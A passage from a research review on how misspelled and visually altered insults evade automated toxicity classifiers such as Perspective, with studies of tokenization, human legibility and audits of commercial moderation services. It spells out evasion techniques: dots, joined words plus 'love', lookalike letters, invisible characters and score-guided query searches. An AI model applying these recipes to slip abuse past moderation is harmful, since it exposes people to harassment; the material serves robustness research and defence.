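Pruthi and colleagues explain this by the number of different inputs an attacker can give the classifier. A whole-word classifier turns almost every misspelling of "beautiful" into the same unknown token, so an attacker who has tried one has in effect tried nearly all of them. A classifier that works with characters or subword tokens receives a different input for each misspelling, and some of those inputs will produce the result the attacker wants. The toy models differ in the same way. Misspelling "idiot" always gives 0.13 in the whole-word version, unless the result is another known word, while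 the score in the character version varies with the misspelling, so an attacker can pick the one that scores lowest.

So the two studies are compatible. A character-based classifier may be hurt less by a typical misspelling and more by the worst one. Which matters more in a comment section depends on how people behave there. The experiment by Gröndahl and colleagues is closer to the case of someone who misspells an insult once without seeing a score, while the one by Pruthi and colleagues is closer to that of someone who sees a warning and keeps rewriting, although few people would have the patience to try every possible edit. Pruthi and colleagues also used film reviews, and a change that flips a lukewarm review from positive to negative might not be enough to hide a blunt insult.

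### Subword tokens and lost meaning

BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, first looks for the whole word in its vocabulary. If the word is missing, it takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning of the word, then does the same with what remains. This works well for regular forms. *Noisy Text Data* (Kumar, Makhija and Gupta, 2020) gives the example of "communicates", which becomes "communicate" and "##s" (the "##" shows that a piece continues a word). BERT has learned something useful about both pieces, and together they come close to the meaning of the whole word.

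BERT's tokenizer splits "natuee", a typo for "nature", into "nat", "##ue" and "##e". None of these pieces carries what BERT learned about "nature", and Kumar and colleagues argue that no combination of them comes close. They add that "nat" can itself mean a supporter of political independence, but this probably matters little, since "nat" is also the first piece of many unrelated rare words. More importantly, the classifier learned about "nature" through a single vocabulary entry, which the misspelling bypasses. Misspelling an insult that has its own entry would have the same effect.

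The damage depends largely on where the error falls. WordPiece works from left to right, so an error near the end of a word often leaves a recognisable beginning. "Robustnesss", an example in *Adv-BERT*, becomes "robust", "##ness" and "##s", which keeps most of the meaning. An early error can produce pieces that are misleading as well as uninformative. *LiteToken* (2026), a paper on cleaning up tokenizer vocabularies, gives the example of "asssembly", which may split into "ass" and "sembly". The first piece could conceivably raise the toxicity score of a harmless word. The second is so rare that a model may have learned little about it. Models whose vocabularies had been cleared of such leftover pieces were better at correcting misspelled words and answering questions that contained them.

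Kumar and colleagues measured the overall effect by replacing random characters with ones from neighbouring keys on the keyboard. BERT's F1 score on film reviews fell from 0.93 to 0.79 with 5% of the characters changed, and to 0.62 with 10%, even though the training text contained the same proportion of errors as the test text. These error rates are high, however. If words average five letters, changing 10% of the letters alters about four words in ten, whereas someone disguising an insult may change only one word.

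They also fed BERT whole words instead of WordPiece tokens, so that every misspelling became the unknown token. On a sentence-similarity test with 10% of the characters changed, BERT scored 0.41 with whole words and 0.65 with WordPiece. Word fragments therefore seem to preserve more information than the unknown token does. The comparison favours WordPiece, though, because BERT had been trained on WordPiece tokens, and whole words did worse even on clean text.

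*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) provides a better-controlled comparison, using 14 language models trained to differ only in their tokenizers. The models answered easy multiple-choice questions, first in standard spelling and then with errors. English spelling errors reduced accuracy by 14% on average, ranging from 6% for the least affected model, which read bytes, to 24% for the most affected. The tokenizers must therefore account for most of that spread, and chance for the rest. The tokenizers differed in several ways, so the experiment can't identify which feature was responsible.

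Two examples in *TokSuite* show that fragmentation is only part of the explanation. "Teh" is such a common typo that a tokenizer built from web text may give it its own entry, so the misspelling stays whole and the model can learn what it means. But a model can also fail on a misspelling that stays whole, if it is a word with a different meaning. Changing "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week made 6 of the 14 models answer wrongly, even though both words are in the vocabularies.

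Large language models can sometimes also reconstruct a word after the tokenizer has split it. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From Tokens to Words*, using Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They split words that normally have a single entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At the best layer, the model's internal representation of the last piece matched the original word more than 80% of the time. When they split words by adding a typo instead, the figure was about 40%.

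Splitting a correctly spelled word does fairly little harm, because the pieces still spell the word and the model can often recover it. A typo also changes the letters, and the model then recovers the word less than half the time at any one layer. It recovered 66% of the misspelled words in at least one layer, so the information isn't always lost, but a classifier built on the model would still have to use it.

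The model probably recognises misspelled words with much of the same machinery it uses for ordinary ones, rather than with a separate spell-checking part of the network. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) identified the neurons most involved in handling typos and switched them off. In one comparison, performance on text with typos was 0.46, against 0.61 with random neurons switched off instead. Performance on clean text also dropped, from 0.91 to 0.73.

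Making a model larger does not obviously solve the problem. Altıntaş and colleagues used the same tokenizer to train models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and altered text of all kinds reduced their accuracy by 26%, 26% and 22% respectively.

### The 34% score

Perspective was a closed system in 2017, so any explanation of why it failed on misspelled insults has to be inferred from its scores. The most useful clue is that it gave most misspelled and random words a score of 34%, according to Hosseini and colleagues.

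A classifier that processed letters or word fragments would normally give different strings different scores. A repeated score of 34% would be expected if the system replaced all these words with one shared representation, such as the unknown token. In the toy model, every unknown word entered alone scores 0.13 for this reason. Jigsaw researchers Lees, Sorensen and colleagues later wrote in *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) that rigid vocabularies are vulnerable to misspellings and obfuscation, but they did not say what had happened in the 2017 tests.

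A shared representation can't fully explain the scores, because the nine altered phrases scored between 2% and 20%, all below 34%. If the unknown word alone scored 34%, the words around it must have lowered the score. The phrase about enjoying the warmer weather scored lowest, and nearly all its other words are pleasant or neutral. On the toy model's scale, 34% corresponds to a total of −0.66 and 2% to −3.89, so the remaining words would have contributed about −3.2. That estimate is meaningful only if Perspective added up its evidence roughly as the toy model does, which nobody outside Jigsaw could check.

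The surrounding words are a simpler explanation for the whole set of scores than the dots. The software may have split "st.upid" into two pieces that had their own entries with low weights, but that wouldn't explain the scores of 20% and 17% for the phrases with "idiiot" and "stuipd", which are misspelled without dots.

Perspective's partial robustness to random changes in the insults fits this explanation less well. If every unknown spelling became the same token, every unknown spelling of "idiot" in a given phrase should have lowered the score by the same amount. Perhaps some of the random changes produced misspellings common enough to have their own entries, as "teh" does in some vocabularies, or perhaps other hostile words kept those scores up. A classifier that also made some use of the letters within words would explain the robustness more directly, but it would make the repeated 34%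 harder to explain. A whole-word vocabulary that includes a few common misspellings seems the most likely explanation.

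## Whether people can still read the altered word

Hosseini and colleagues tested no readers in 2017, which hardly mattered because anyone can read a misspelling like "idiiot". Testing matters more for heavier alterations, because the person who altered a word already knows what it says and is a poor judge of whether others can read it.

An altered insult can fail with readers in three ways. They may not be able to work out the word. They may work it out but no longer take it as an insult, for instance because the spelling makes it look like a joke. Or it may take so much effort that someone skimming a long thread moves on. Researchers have tested fairly well whether readers can work out the word, but they have tested effort mostly indirectly and have hardly tested whether readers still take the word as an insult.

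### Why counting changed characters is a poor substitute

Many programs that alter text control legibility only by limiting how many characters they change. The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. For example, *All You Need is "Leet"* (Kahu and Ahuja, 2025) uses edit distance to report how much each alteration changed a hateful tweet.

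"Idiiot" is one edit away from "idiot" and easy to read. "Dub" is also one edit away from "dumb", but Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) give it in *Perturbations in the Wild* as an example of an alteration that loses the meaning. "Garage" is one edit away from "garbage", and readers have no reason to suspect the change. A word can also stay readable after more edits. "Stuppppid" is three edits from "stupid" and still easy to read. One of Kahu and Ahuja's alterations puts five invisible characters between each pair of neighbouring letters, so "idiot" ends up 20 edits from the original but looks the same.

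Edit distance fails to measure how readable an altered word is because it ignores whether the new character looks or sounds like the old one, where in the word the change falls, whether the result is another word, and what the rest of the sentence says.

Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, tested how well the amount of change to a word predicts whether people can still read it. They collected people's judgments of words in which a program had replaced some letters with lookalikes. They then trained a simple model on the share of letters replaced and how distant the lookalikes were from the original letters. It classified 68% of the words correctly as legible or illegible, compared with 51% for calling every word legible. Their best model, which worked from images of the words, classified 87% correctly.

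The two numbers worked better for predicting which of two versions of the same word was more legible. These predictions were correct 74% of the time, but only 64% when the two versions had similar shares of replaced letters. Seth and colleagues conclude that legibility is not a simple function of these numbers. That seems right, though the numbers are still useful. A word with most of its letters replaced is usually harder to read than the same word with one replaced, but the count is a poor guide to whether a reader can read either version.

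Le and colleagues added sound to the measure, using an extended version of Soundex, an old method for indexing surnames. Soundex keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the other consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" get the same code. A spelling counted as a variant of a word if the two shared a sound code and were within a small edit distance of each other. This matches "republikan" to "republican", but it can also wrongly match different words that sound alike, such as "maim" and "mam" (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023, *NoisyHate*).

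### First and last letters

Programs that imitate typos often keep a word's first and last letters. The programs of Li and colleagues, Gröndahl and colleagues, and Kahu and Ahuja never delete or swap either letter. The misspellings in the 2017 table, which Hosseini and colleagues made by hand, all keep both letters too.

A text that circulated by email in 2003 claimed that people can read words with jumbled letters without difficulty as long as the first and last letters are in place. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Raeding Wrods With Jubmled Lettres* by timing people as they read sentences with swapped letters. Reading speed fell by 11% when the swaps were inside words, 26% at the ends of words and 36% at the beginnings.

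Jumbling the middle of a word does slow reading, contrary to the email, though the email was right that the ends matter more. An 11% loss of speed over whole sentences is small, and a single altered insult in a comment would presumably slow the reader much less.

Keeping the first and last letters doesn't guarantee that people can still read the word, however. "Dub" and "garage" keep the end letters of "dumb" and "garbage" but are different words. Short words are especially risky to alter because they have few inner letters and a small change often produces another word. Li and colleagues swap letters only in words longer than four letters, and Kahu and Ahuja leave words of fewer than four letters unchanged. Le and colleagues also count "gabrage" among the alterations that distort the meaning, which seems too strict, since most people would probably read it correctly in a sentence about rubbish.

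### Asking people to recover the text

The most direct test is to have people type out what they think the original said. Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) did this in *Text Processing Like Humans Do* with six university employees and students who had native or near-native English. Their program, VIPER, replaces characters with visually similar ones, such as accented letters. Each character in a sentence had the same chance of being altered, from 20% to 80% in the harder conditions.

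Eger and colleagues scored each answer by its edit distance from the original sentence. This is a sound use of edit distance because it counts the reader's mistakes rather than the changes to the text. On average the readers recovered at least 93% of the characters in every condition, even when the program had altered about 80% of them.

Readers could get 93% of characters right and still differ widely in how many words they got right. If the mistakes fell independently and every word had five letters, readers would get about 70% of words entirely right (0.93<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.70). If the mistakes clustered in a few words that readers could not make out, the figure would be closer to 93%. Some mistakes also had nothing to do with legibility. Readers copied only 72.5% of the unaltered sentences perfectly, slightly fewer than the 75% they copied perfectly when simple accents were added. Eger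 and colleagues think that the unusual quotation marks in the texts caused much of this.

Readers also made more mistakes when the program chose lookalikes by comparing images of characters than when it used their official descriptions, probably because the image method can turn one letter into another, such as "h" into "b". *Visual Attack and Defense on Text* (2020) similarly reports that many characters selected by image similarity are hard for people to recognise, such as those closest to "Q".

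None of this involved insults. The sentences came from a standard collection for testing language software, and one is about a professor at Columbia Law School. They were also complete, so a reader who could not make out one word could use the others to guess it. Numbers were especially hard to recover, which makes sense because context rarely determines a number.

Seth and colleagues removed the context. They started from 7,600 common English words of 4 to 14 letters and showed 150 crowd workers two altered versions of the same word, with the original hidden. The workers marked one version as more legible, both as equally legible or neither as legible. For the pairs in the test set, three workers answered separately:

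- In 49.1% of pairs, all three gave the same answer.
- In 43.6%, two of the three agreed.
- In 7.3%, all three gave different answers.

If three people chose at random among four answers, all three would differ 37.5% of the time. The workers did so less often, so their judgments clearly had some shared basis. Still, at least one worker disagreed on about half of the pairs. Disagreement is probably lower for ordinary alterations, because Seth and colleagues deliberately made each round of pairs harder to tell apart than the last.

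The workers reported whether they could read a word but did not have to type it. Someone who reads "ban" without trouble will call it legible even if the original was "man". Seth and colleagues excluded three-letter words to make such cases rarer. They also removed swear words and slurs to spare the workers, so their results apply to insults only if people recognise an altered insult about as well as an altered neutral word. Insults could be easier to recognise, because readers may expect one at a certain point in an angry comment, or harder, because readers may be less used to seeing a particular insult in print.

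### Is it still an insult?

Li and colleagues came closest to testing whether people can still read altered words. They gave crowd workers 500 unaltered texts and 500 altered ones that had each fooled a classifier. The workers labelled each text as toxic or non-toxic, or as negative or positive if it was a film review. They collected 3,177 usable labels from 297 workers. The workers gave 95.5% of the unaltered texts and 94.9% of the altered ones their original label, and most of the errors were on a few texts that were ambiguous anyway.

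The difference of 0.6 percentage points is reassuring, but it combines toxic comments with film reviews and is based on labels for whole texts, not on whether workers could read the altered words. The toxic comments averaged 55 words, and the program typically changed about 10% of those words in the experiments where it had access to the classifier's internals. A worker could often have labelled such a comment correctly without reading any of the altered words. Some of the changes were ordinary synonyms, which anyone can read.

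But *ReinforceBug* (2021), which presents a rival program, tested Li and colleagues' program and found that it altered more than 59% of the words on average, too many for a reader to ignore. The test texts included emails and tweets, and the program sometimes altered web addresses, which stops them from working. A paid worker may still label such a text correctly, but it may look like gibberish to everyone else.

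A correct label also doesn't measure how insulting a word feels. An asterisk in the middle of "stupid" is a common way to soften a rude word, so some readers may find the result milder than the original. Other spellings turn a neutral word into an abusive one. Le and colleagues found people writing "democRATs", and Ye and colleagues found "repubLIEcans". A useful study would ask people to rate how hurtful the same insult is in its standard and altered spellings.

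### How much effort it takes

Li and colleagues also asked their workers to mark suspicious words and expressions. The workers marked 30.1% of the changes the program added and 38.0% of the errors already in the texts. If people don't notice most of the misspellings, the misspellings probably don't make the text much harder to read. But a worker who notices an error may not bother to mark it, so the share they noticed could be higher. Inserted spaces were the easiest change to find and synonyms the hardest.

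In Seth and colleagues' study, workers typically finished 20 pairs in 30 to 45 seconds, or about two seconds a pair. That suggests they recognized the words quickly instead of puzzling them out, although being paid 12 cents per batch of 20 also gave them a reason to hurry. Ye and colleagues instead required workers to spend at least five seconds on each sentence, and Le and colleagues required at least 30 seconds on each question. These minimums improve the quality of the answers but make the task less like reading a comment section, where people read quickly and are not paid.

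### Spellings that people actually write

Most of these experiments used spellings generated by a program. *CRYPTEXT* (2023) describes a searchable database of altered spellings written by people. It distinguishes a perturbation, which is any altered version of a text, whether made by a person or a program, from an adversarial text, which must also fool a classifier. Earlier work had tended to combine the two. The distinction is helpful because people alter spellings for many reasons, and a collection limited to successful evasions would miss most of them.

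Le and colleagues built the largest collection of altered spellings written by people described here, with more than 600,000 spellings. They drew these from over 18 million sentences in nine sources, including Wikipedia, Reddit, Twitter and online news comments. The spellings were more varied than those that programs generate. People repeated letters, hyphenated words, replaced letters with others that sound the same, and used capitals to bring out a second meaning.

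They then checked how many of each method's spellings of offensive words appear in real comments. For Reddit, they used five very common offensive words and counted a spelling only if at least 50 different people had written it. For news sites, they used a list of more than 3,000 words and searched 34 million comments.

| Method | Spellings found on Reddit | Spellings found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
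| Le and colleagues' collection | 82.4% (266 of 323) | 55.7% (about 16,000 of 29,000) |
| TextBugger | 51.6% (126 of 244) | 7.1% (about 11,000 of 152,000) |
| VIPER | 3.2% (1 of 31) | 0.13% (25 of about 19,000) |
| DeepWordBug | 0% (0 of 31) | 0.27% (51 of about 19,000) |

The percentages make TextBugger, Li and colleagues' program, look worse than it is. It generated about five times as many spellings for the news test as Le and colleagues' collection held, and 11,000 of them appeared in real comments, compared with 16,000 from the collection. TextBugger produces many of the spellings people use, along with many they don't. A spelling that nobody has used can also be easy to read. Only one of VIPER's 31 spellings turned up on Reddit, yet Eger and colleagues' readers could read VIPER's output well.

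Le and colleagues also compared the two kinds of spelling with human readers. They started from toxic comments that both their own program and TextBugger had altered successfully. Each reader saw the original and both altered versions, and chose the one that better preserved the meaning. In a separate task, readers chose the version that a person was more likely to have written. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means that readers always chose the human spellings, the averages were:

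| Readers | Better preserves the meaning | More likely written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Professional annotators | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Each average rests on only about 50 cases, but the preference was statistically significant in all four. The result only compares the two versions of a comment, and both might have been easy to read. Readers could also see the original, so they did not have to work out what the altered words were. Le and colleagues write that earlier programs generally assumed that the meaning survived, without testing it. That is unfair to Li and colleagues and to Eger and colleagues, who both tested readers.

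Misspellings written by people can also fail when a program chooses where to put them. In *NoisyHate*, Ye and colleagues took comments from a news-commenting platform, found the word that contributed most to each comment's toxicity, and replaced it with a spelling from Le and colleagues' collection. Five crowd workers compared each altered sentence with its clean version, clicked on the altered word, and judged the quality of the alteration.

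Ye and colleagues dropped 413 of the set's 2,120 sentences because workers had not correctly located the altered word. The workers judged 1,339 of the remaining 1,707 (78.4%) to be of high quality. The workers rejected more than 30% of the spellings with missing letters, such as "stupd", or with special characters, such as "st*pid", but only about 11% of those with meaningful capitals. Ye and colleagues think that a missing or covered letter makes it harder for readers to connect the altered sentence with the clean one, and that meaningful capitals did well because inventing them takes human insight and knowledge of the context.

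The workers could see the clean sentence, so these figures measure whether an alteration seemed acceptable, a looser test than whether a reader could recover the word. The figures do show that a spelling that works for one writer in one comment may not suit another. A person who respells a word can see the sentence around it and usually has some idea of who will read it.

### When moderation changes the spelling

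People also invent spellings in response to a rule. Instagram banned searches for several tags used on posts promoting eating disorders, and put warnings on others. In *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users switched to respelled tags, and that the spellings became more complex over time.

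An altered tag has to be readable, as an altered insult does, but people also need to know its exact spelling to search for it. The further a spelling moves from the standard form, the more members probably rely on having learned it from each other rather than on recognizing it at sight. A newcomer may then be unable to work out the original word, even though regulars still understand it at once.

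Algospeak is written for readers who can decode it, but Fillies and colleagues tested it only on language models. The models recovered unknown spellings, which is indirect evidence that people could read them too. If a model failed to recover a spelling, that would be weaker evidence that people could not read it, because people can be much better at this.

### Who is reading

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, collected altered Korean spellings from reviews on sites such as Agoda, Google Maps and Booking.com. One of their example phrases means roughly "that only Koreans can make out", so at least some of these writers apparently chose spellings that Koreans could read but other readers could not.

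Lee and colleagues turned the patterns into rules, applied two to four kinds of alteration to each sentence, and asked three native speakers to restore 500 of the altered sentences. The researchers scored the answers with chrF, which measures how many short runs of characters an answer shares with the original, on a scale from 0 to 100. The native speakers averaged 82.1, while a language model the researchers had trained for the task scored 36.3.

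The alterations rely on what Korean readers know. Written Korean groups letters into syllable blocks, so a writer can change one part of a block and keep nearly the same sound. Many Koreans can also read some Latin and Chinese characters, which lets writers mix scripts within a phrase. Someone who learned Korean as an adult might find the same text much harder to read, but Lee and colleagues did not test second-language readers.

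The English studies have the same gap. Eger and colleagues chose people with native or near-native English. Le and colleagues recruited their crowd workers in North America, as did Ye and colleagues. Second-language readers know fewer words and have seen fewer casual misspellings, so they would probably recognize fewer of the altered words. Some people in a discussion may therefore read a comment as an insult while others cannot understand it, even if its writer considers it plainly readable.

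Familiarity with a community also helps people read altered words. When Le and colleagues asked readers why a spelling looked human-written, some said they had seen it in comments on Reddit or YouTube, and others judged by how often it came up in a search of Reddit. A contractor who reviews comments from dozens of sites lacks the familiarity of a moderator who has worked on one forum for years, and may approve an insult that the forum's regulars understand.

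None of these experiments covered screen readers, which turn text into speech or braille for blind users. The software works from the characters themselves, not from what they look like. A spelling that keeps the sound, such as "republikan", would probably come through well, but a word with letters from several alphabets might come out garbled, even if a sighted reader barely notices the change. Kahu and Ahuja say that invisible characters do not affect readability because the altered text looks identical to the original, but that reason applies only to people who read by sight.

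## Tests on deployed moderation services since 2017

The 2017 table shows how Perspective scored nine phrases just after its launch. Several research groups have tested live services since then. In two of their main results, altered text got past Perspective 42% and 86.8% of the time. The figures differ partly because the researchers counted differently.

### What a test has to report

A figure like 42% is hard to interpret without five other facts:

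- When the researchers scored the texts, because the same text can get a different score a few months later.
- Which version of the service they tested, if the company discloses it.
- Which threshold they used.
- How they chose the texts. A comment full of swear words takes more work to disguise than a sentence with one mild insult.
- Whether people confirmed that the altered texts were still toxic. If they were not, the low scores may be correct.

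Hartmann and colleagues note in their 2026 review that Perspective had no public version identifier, so nobody outside Jigsaw could report exactly which version they had tested. Researchers also often leave out the date of their tests, though it is easy to report.

### The 2017 phrases, scored again

Gröndahl and colleagues ran the nine phrases through Perspective again for their 2018 paper. They scored each phrase unaltered, with the 2017 alteration, and with its spaces removed and "love" added.

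| Altered words | Unaltered | 2017 alteration | Spaces removed, "love" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| "idiiot" | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| "st.upid" (warmer weather) | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| "i.diots", "un.educated" | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| "idiiots", "nationaalists", "l.ies" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| "st.upid", "ig.norant" | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| "stuipd" | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| "id.iots" | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
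| "mo.ron" | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| "S c r e w" | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.35 |

The altered phrases now averaged 0.72, compared with 0.14 in 2017. The phrase with "idiiot" scored almost as high as its unaltered version, but the one about warmer weather rose only from 0.02 to 0.38. The average for the unaltered phrases also rose, from 0.85 to 0.94, so Jigsaw had probably changed more than how it handled misspellings.

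Dots still lowered the scores more than the other changes did. The five phrases altered only with dots averaged 0.61, while "idiiot" and "stuipd" scored 0.94 and 0.82. One possible reason is that Jigsaw had added common misspellings to the training data but few words with dots. The surrounding words also differ between phrases, so nine examples are too few to be sure.

Whether the 2017 alterations had stopped working depends on the threshold. A site with a threshold of 0.5 would have caught eight of the nine altered phrases, but it would have caught three at 0.8, the default in the Coral Project's commenting software. Kahu and Ahuja also retested the 2017 alterations and called them "futile" because the scores were now high, but they gave no figures.

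All nine joined-up phrases scored below 0.40, the upper limit of the range that Perspective labelled "unlikely to be considered toxic". Eight of them scored either 0.35 or 0.37, although the phrases had little in common. One would expect this if the classifier received each phrase as a single unknown token. The ninth scored 0.15, which doesn't fit that explanation, and the paper doesn't explain why.

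Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022), in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, tested removing spaces and adding "love" separately on Perspective, which Gröndahl and colleagues had not done. Perspective recognised 68% of their 240 offensive tweets at a threshold of 0.5 before any changes. Removing the spaces lowered the detection rate by 34 percentage points, adding "love" lowered it by 1 point, and doing both lowered it by 38 points. Removing the spaces therefore accounted for nearly all of the combined drop. Putting a space after every character, as in "S c r e w", lowered the rate by only 2 points.

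Neither group asked people to read the joined-up texts, and many readers would probably skip a long comment in this form.

### Altering text with a stand-in classifier

All the alterations so far follow a fixed recipe. Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, wanted a program that picks the most damaging characters to change, which normally requires access to the classifier's internals. They had no such access to Perspective, so they built a stand-in:

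1. They trained their own toxicity classifier on 160,000 Wikipedia comments that Alphabet had released.
2. They used its internals to find the single character replacement that would lower the score most, and repeated this until the classifier gave the comment a low score.
3. They trained a second network on the resulting examples to predict which character to replace next and what to replace it with. This network was 19 to 39 times faster than the search it imitated.
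4. They used it to alter 136 randomly chosen toxic comments until their own classifier no longer counted them as toxic, and only then sent the comments to Perspective.

In a test by Gil and colleagues, replacing about five characters per comment lowered the average Perspective score from 0.9 to 0.67 and moved 42% of the comments out of the toxic range. They counted scores above 0.7 as toxic, scores below 0.3 as non-toxic and scores in between as uncertain, so the 42% includes comments that fell only to "uncertain". A site that flagged comments scoring above 0.5 would have missed fewer of them.

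The choice of characters mattered a great deal. Random replacements had to change an average of 56 characters to evade the stand-in classifier. This agrees with the 2017 finding that Perspective was fairly robust to random changes, and it suggests that accidental typos are much less likely to evade a classifier than changes chosen by searching for its weaknesses.

Five people judged a mixture of 150 toxic, harmless and altered sentences. They called 89.8% of the unaltered toxic sentences toxic, and 87.6% of the altered ones. Perspective did not score these altered sentences, which came from a different variant of the program. That variant typically replaced more characters, so the comments Perspective did score were probably at least as readable.

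Rusert and colleagues also used stand-in classifiers, but they took their replacement words from real tweets. They collected 13 million deleted tweets, expecting that users or moderators had reported many of them as offensive. They discarded every tweet that any of several classifiers recognised as offensive, which left 8.5 million. They used the remaining tweets to adjust a set of word representations so that disguised spellings moved closer to the words they stood for. A program then replaced the most offensive words in a tweet with close neighbours until the stand-in classifier no longer flagged it.

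They tried several versions of this method on two collections of tweets. Perspective's detection rate started at 68% on the first collection and fell by 15 to 34 points. On the second, it started at 97% and fell by 39 to 50 points. The second collection's creators had labelled it partly with classifiers, so it may contain mostly tweets that are easy to classify, which would leave more room for a fall.

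Some of the replacements were ordinary words, such as "inconsiderate" for "disrespectful", so these figures do not measure misspelling alone. Crowd workers compared 50 altered tweets from the second collection with the originals and found that 31 kept the full meaning, 17 kept part of it and 2 lost it. They were not asked whether the altered tweets were still offensive, and a lower score may have been right where the meaning had softened.

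### Where the 86.8% comes from

Kahu and Ahuja posted their paper in May 2025. In its summary, they report that their best method evaded detection for 86.8% of hateful text, a figure that applies only to Perspective. Their best result against HateSonar, an open-source classifier, was 68.19%.

The experiments are probably about six years older than the posting date. The paper gives no date for them, but the latest date in its reference list is 1 May 2019, and it describes Perspective as a network built on GloVe, a design that Jigsaw later replaced with a byte-level model. Rusert and colleagues also describe the GloVe design, so neither paper is good evidence about the byte-level version.

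The texts were 20,705 tweets from 2014 and 2015. Kahu and Ahuja treated scores above 0.66 as toxic and scores from 0.33 to 0.66 as "maybe toxic". A tweet that fell from 0.67 to 0.65 therefore counted as a success, though few sites would treat those two scores differently. They also divided the number of successes by the total number of tweets, including those Perspective had not originally scored as toxic, so 86.8% is not exactly the share of toxic tweets that got through.

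The method that succeeded for 86.8% of the tweets replaced spaces with underscores and some letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. Swapping letters in the two most toxic words, which is much closer to an ordinary misspelling, succeeded for 31.2%. The lower figure is more useful for comparison with 2017, and it suggests that by about 2019 a simple typo usually failed to move a tweet out of the toxic range.

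Kahu and Ahuja informally checked whether the altered sentences kept their hateful meaning by showing some to their classmates during a project presentation. The classmates unanimously agreed that the meaning had survived, but they were not independent judges, since they answered together and in front of Kahu and Ahuja.

### Texts that got no score

For some heavily altered tweets, Perspective returned the error message "Perspective needs more training data to work in this language" instead of a score. Kahu and Ahuja suspected that the lookalike letters, which come from alphabets such as Cyrillic and Greek, caused the error. The service probably identified the tweets as text in a language it did not support.

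They reported success rates both with and without these tweets, and the difference gives the share that got no score.

| Kind of alteration | Left the toxic range | Got no score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters | 31.2% | 0% | 31.2% |
| Lookalike letters | 57.2% | 16.0% | 73.2% |
| Spaces removed | 79.8% | 3.6% | 83.4% |
| Invisible characters and lookalike letters | 49.7% | 33.9% | 83.6% |
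| Underscores and lookalike letters | 79.8% | 7.0% | 86.8% |

The headline figure counts an unscored tweet as an evasion, which is correct for a site that publishes anything without a score. If the site holds such comments for a moderator, the alteration draws attention to the comment, so the success rate drops to 79.8% for the best method and from 83.6% to 49.7% for invisible characters combined with lookalike letters.

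Holding unscored text for review seems sensible, though the amount of review work depends on the languages a site's users write in. Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues sent Perspective about 6.16 million texts from 77 public datasets, and about 265,000 (4.3%) got no score. The failures were concentrated in languages that Perspective did not support, such as Turkish and Finnish. An English-language site would probably have far fewer texts to review. A site with many Turkish readers would delay many harmless comments and need moderators who read Turkish.

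A site can also specify a comment's language when using Perspective, as Hartmann and colleagues did for the supported languages. Doing so might produce a score for an English comment written with a few Cyrillic letters, but the score could still be low because the altered words would remain unfamiliar.

### An audit of five commercial services

Most of these experiments tested Perspective because it was free and widely used. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, compared it with four other services: OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and Google's Natural Language API. They sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024. They ran the first two of their three experiments twice, months apart, and got consistent results.

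The audit's perturbation experiment changed only the names of social groups in neutral sentences, so it does not measure the effect of misspellings. The audit's main comparison does show how much toxic text the services missed when nobody had tried to disguise it. The table gives the results for two datasets with equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts. Civil Comments contains long comments by real people, and the abuse in them is mostly explicit. ToxiGen contains partly machine-written hate speech that avoids slurs and swear words.

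| Service | Civil Comments: toxic texts missed | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: toxic texts missed | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1% | 7.5% | 51.9% | 7.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 1.8% | 58.4% | 35.5% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft | 28.1% | 20.4% | 63.9% | 16.4% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% | 17.1% | 33.2% | 5.6% |
| Perspective | 20.9% | 3.3% | 75.4% | 1.2% |

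OpenAI's ToxiGen figures should be treated with some caution because the paper reports an accuracy of 70.3%, while error rates of 33.2% and 5.6% on a balanced dataset imply about 81%.

Perspective missed about a fifth of the toxic texts in Civil Comments even with their spelling unaltered. A test that starts only with texts the service already catches excludes these misses, so its success rate measures how much additional abuse gets through. Google's service missed very few toxic texts in the same dataset, but it flagged more than half of the harmless comments. Such overflagging might look like robustness in a misspelling test that reported only missed insults.

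Perspective missed three quarters of the toxic texts in ToxiGen despite an AUC-ROC of 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught more. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that companies give their customers better guidance on choosing a threshold.

Other recent audits have moved away from toxicity scores for text. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) covers three commercial services that check images, and concludes that sites should not rely on such a service alone because simple changes to a picture cause it problems. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. None reliably agreed with community members about which uses were derogatory. Because these errors concern meaning, better handling of misspellings would not necessarily fix them.

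### Trying out wordings against a visible score

Someone who can see a comment's toxicity score can use it to search for a wording that gets through. If a change lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.82 and the comment is still rejected, the writer can see that the change helped and add another. A writer who sees only the rejection would think the change had failed.

Kahu and Ahuja used the scores to find which words to alter. They removed each word of a tweet in turn, scored the remaining text and noted how far the score fell. A tweet of 20 words takes 21 queries, one for the original and one for each shortened version.

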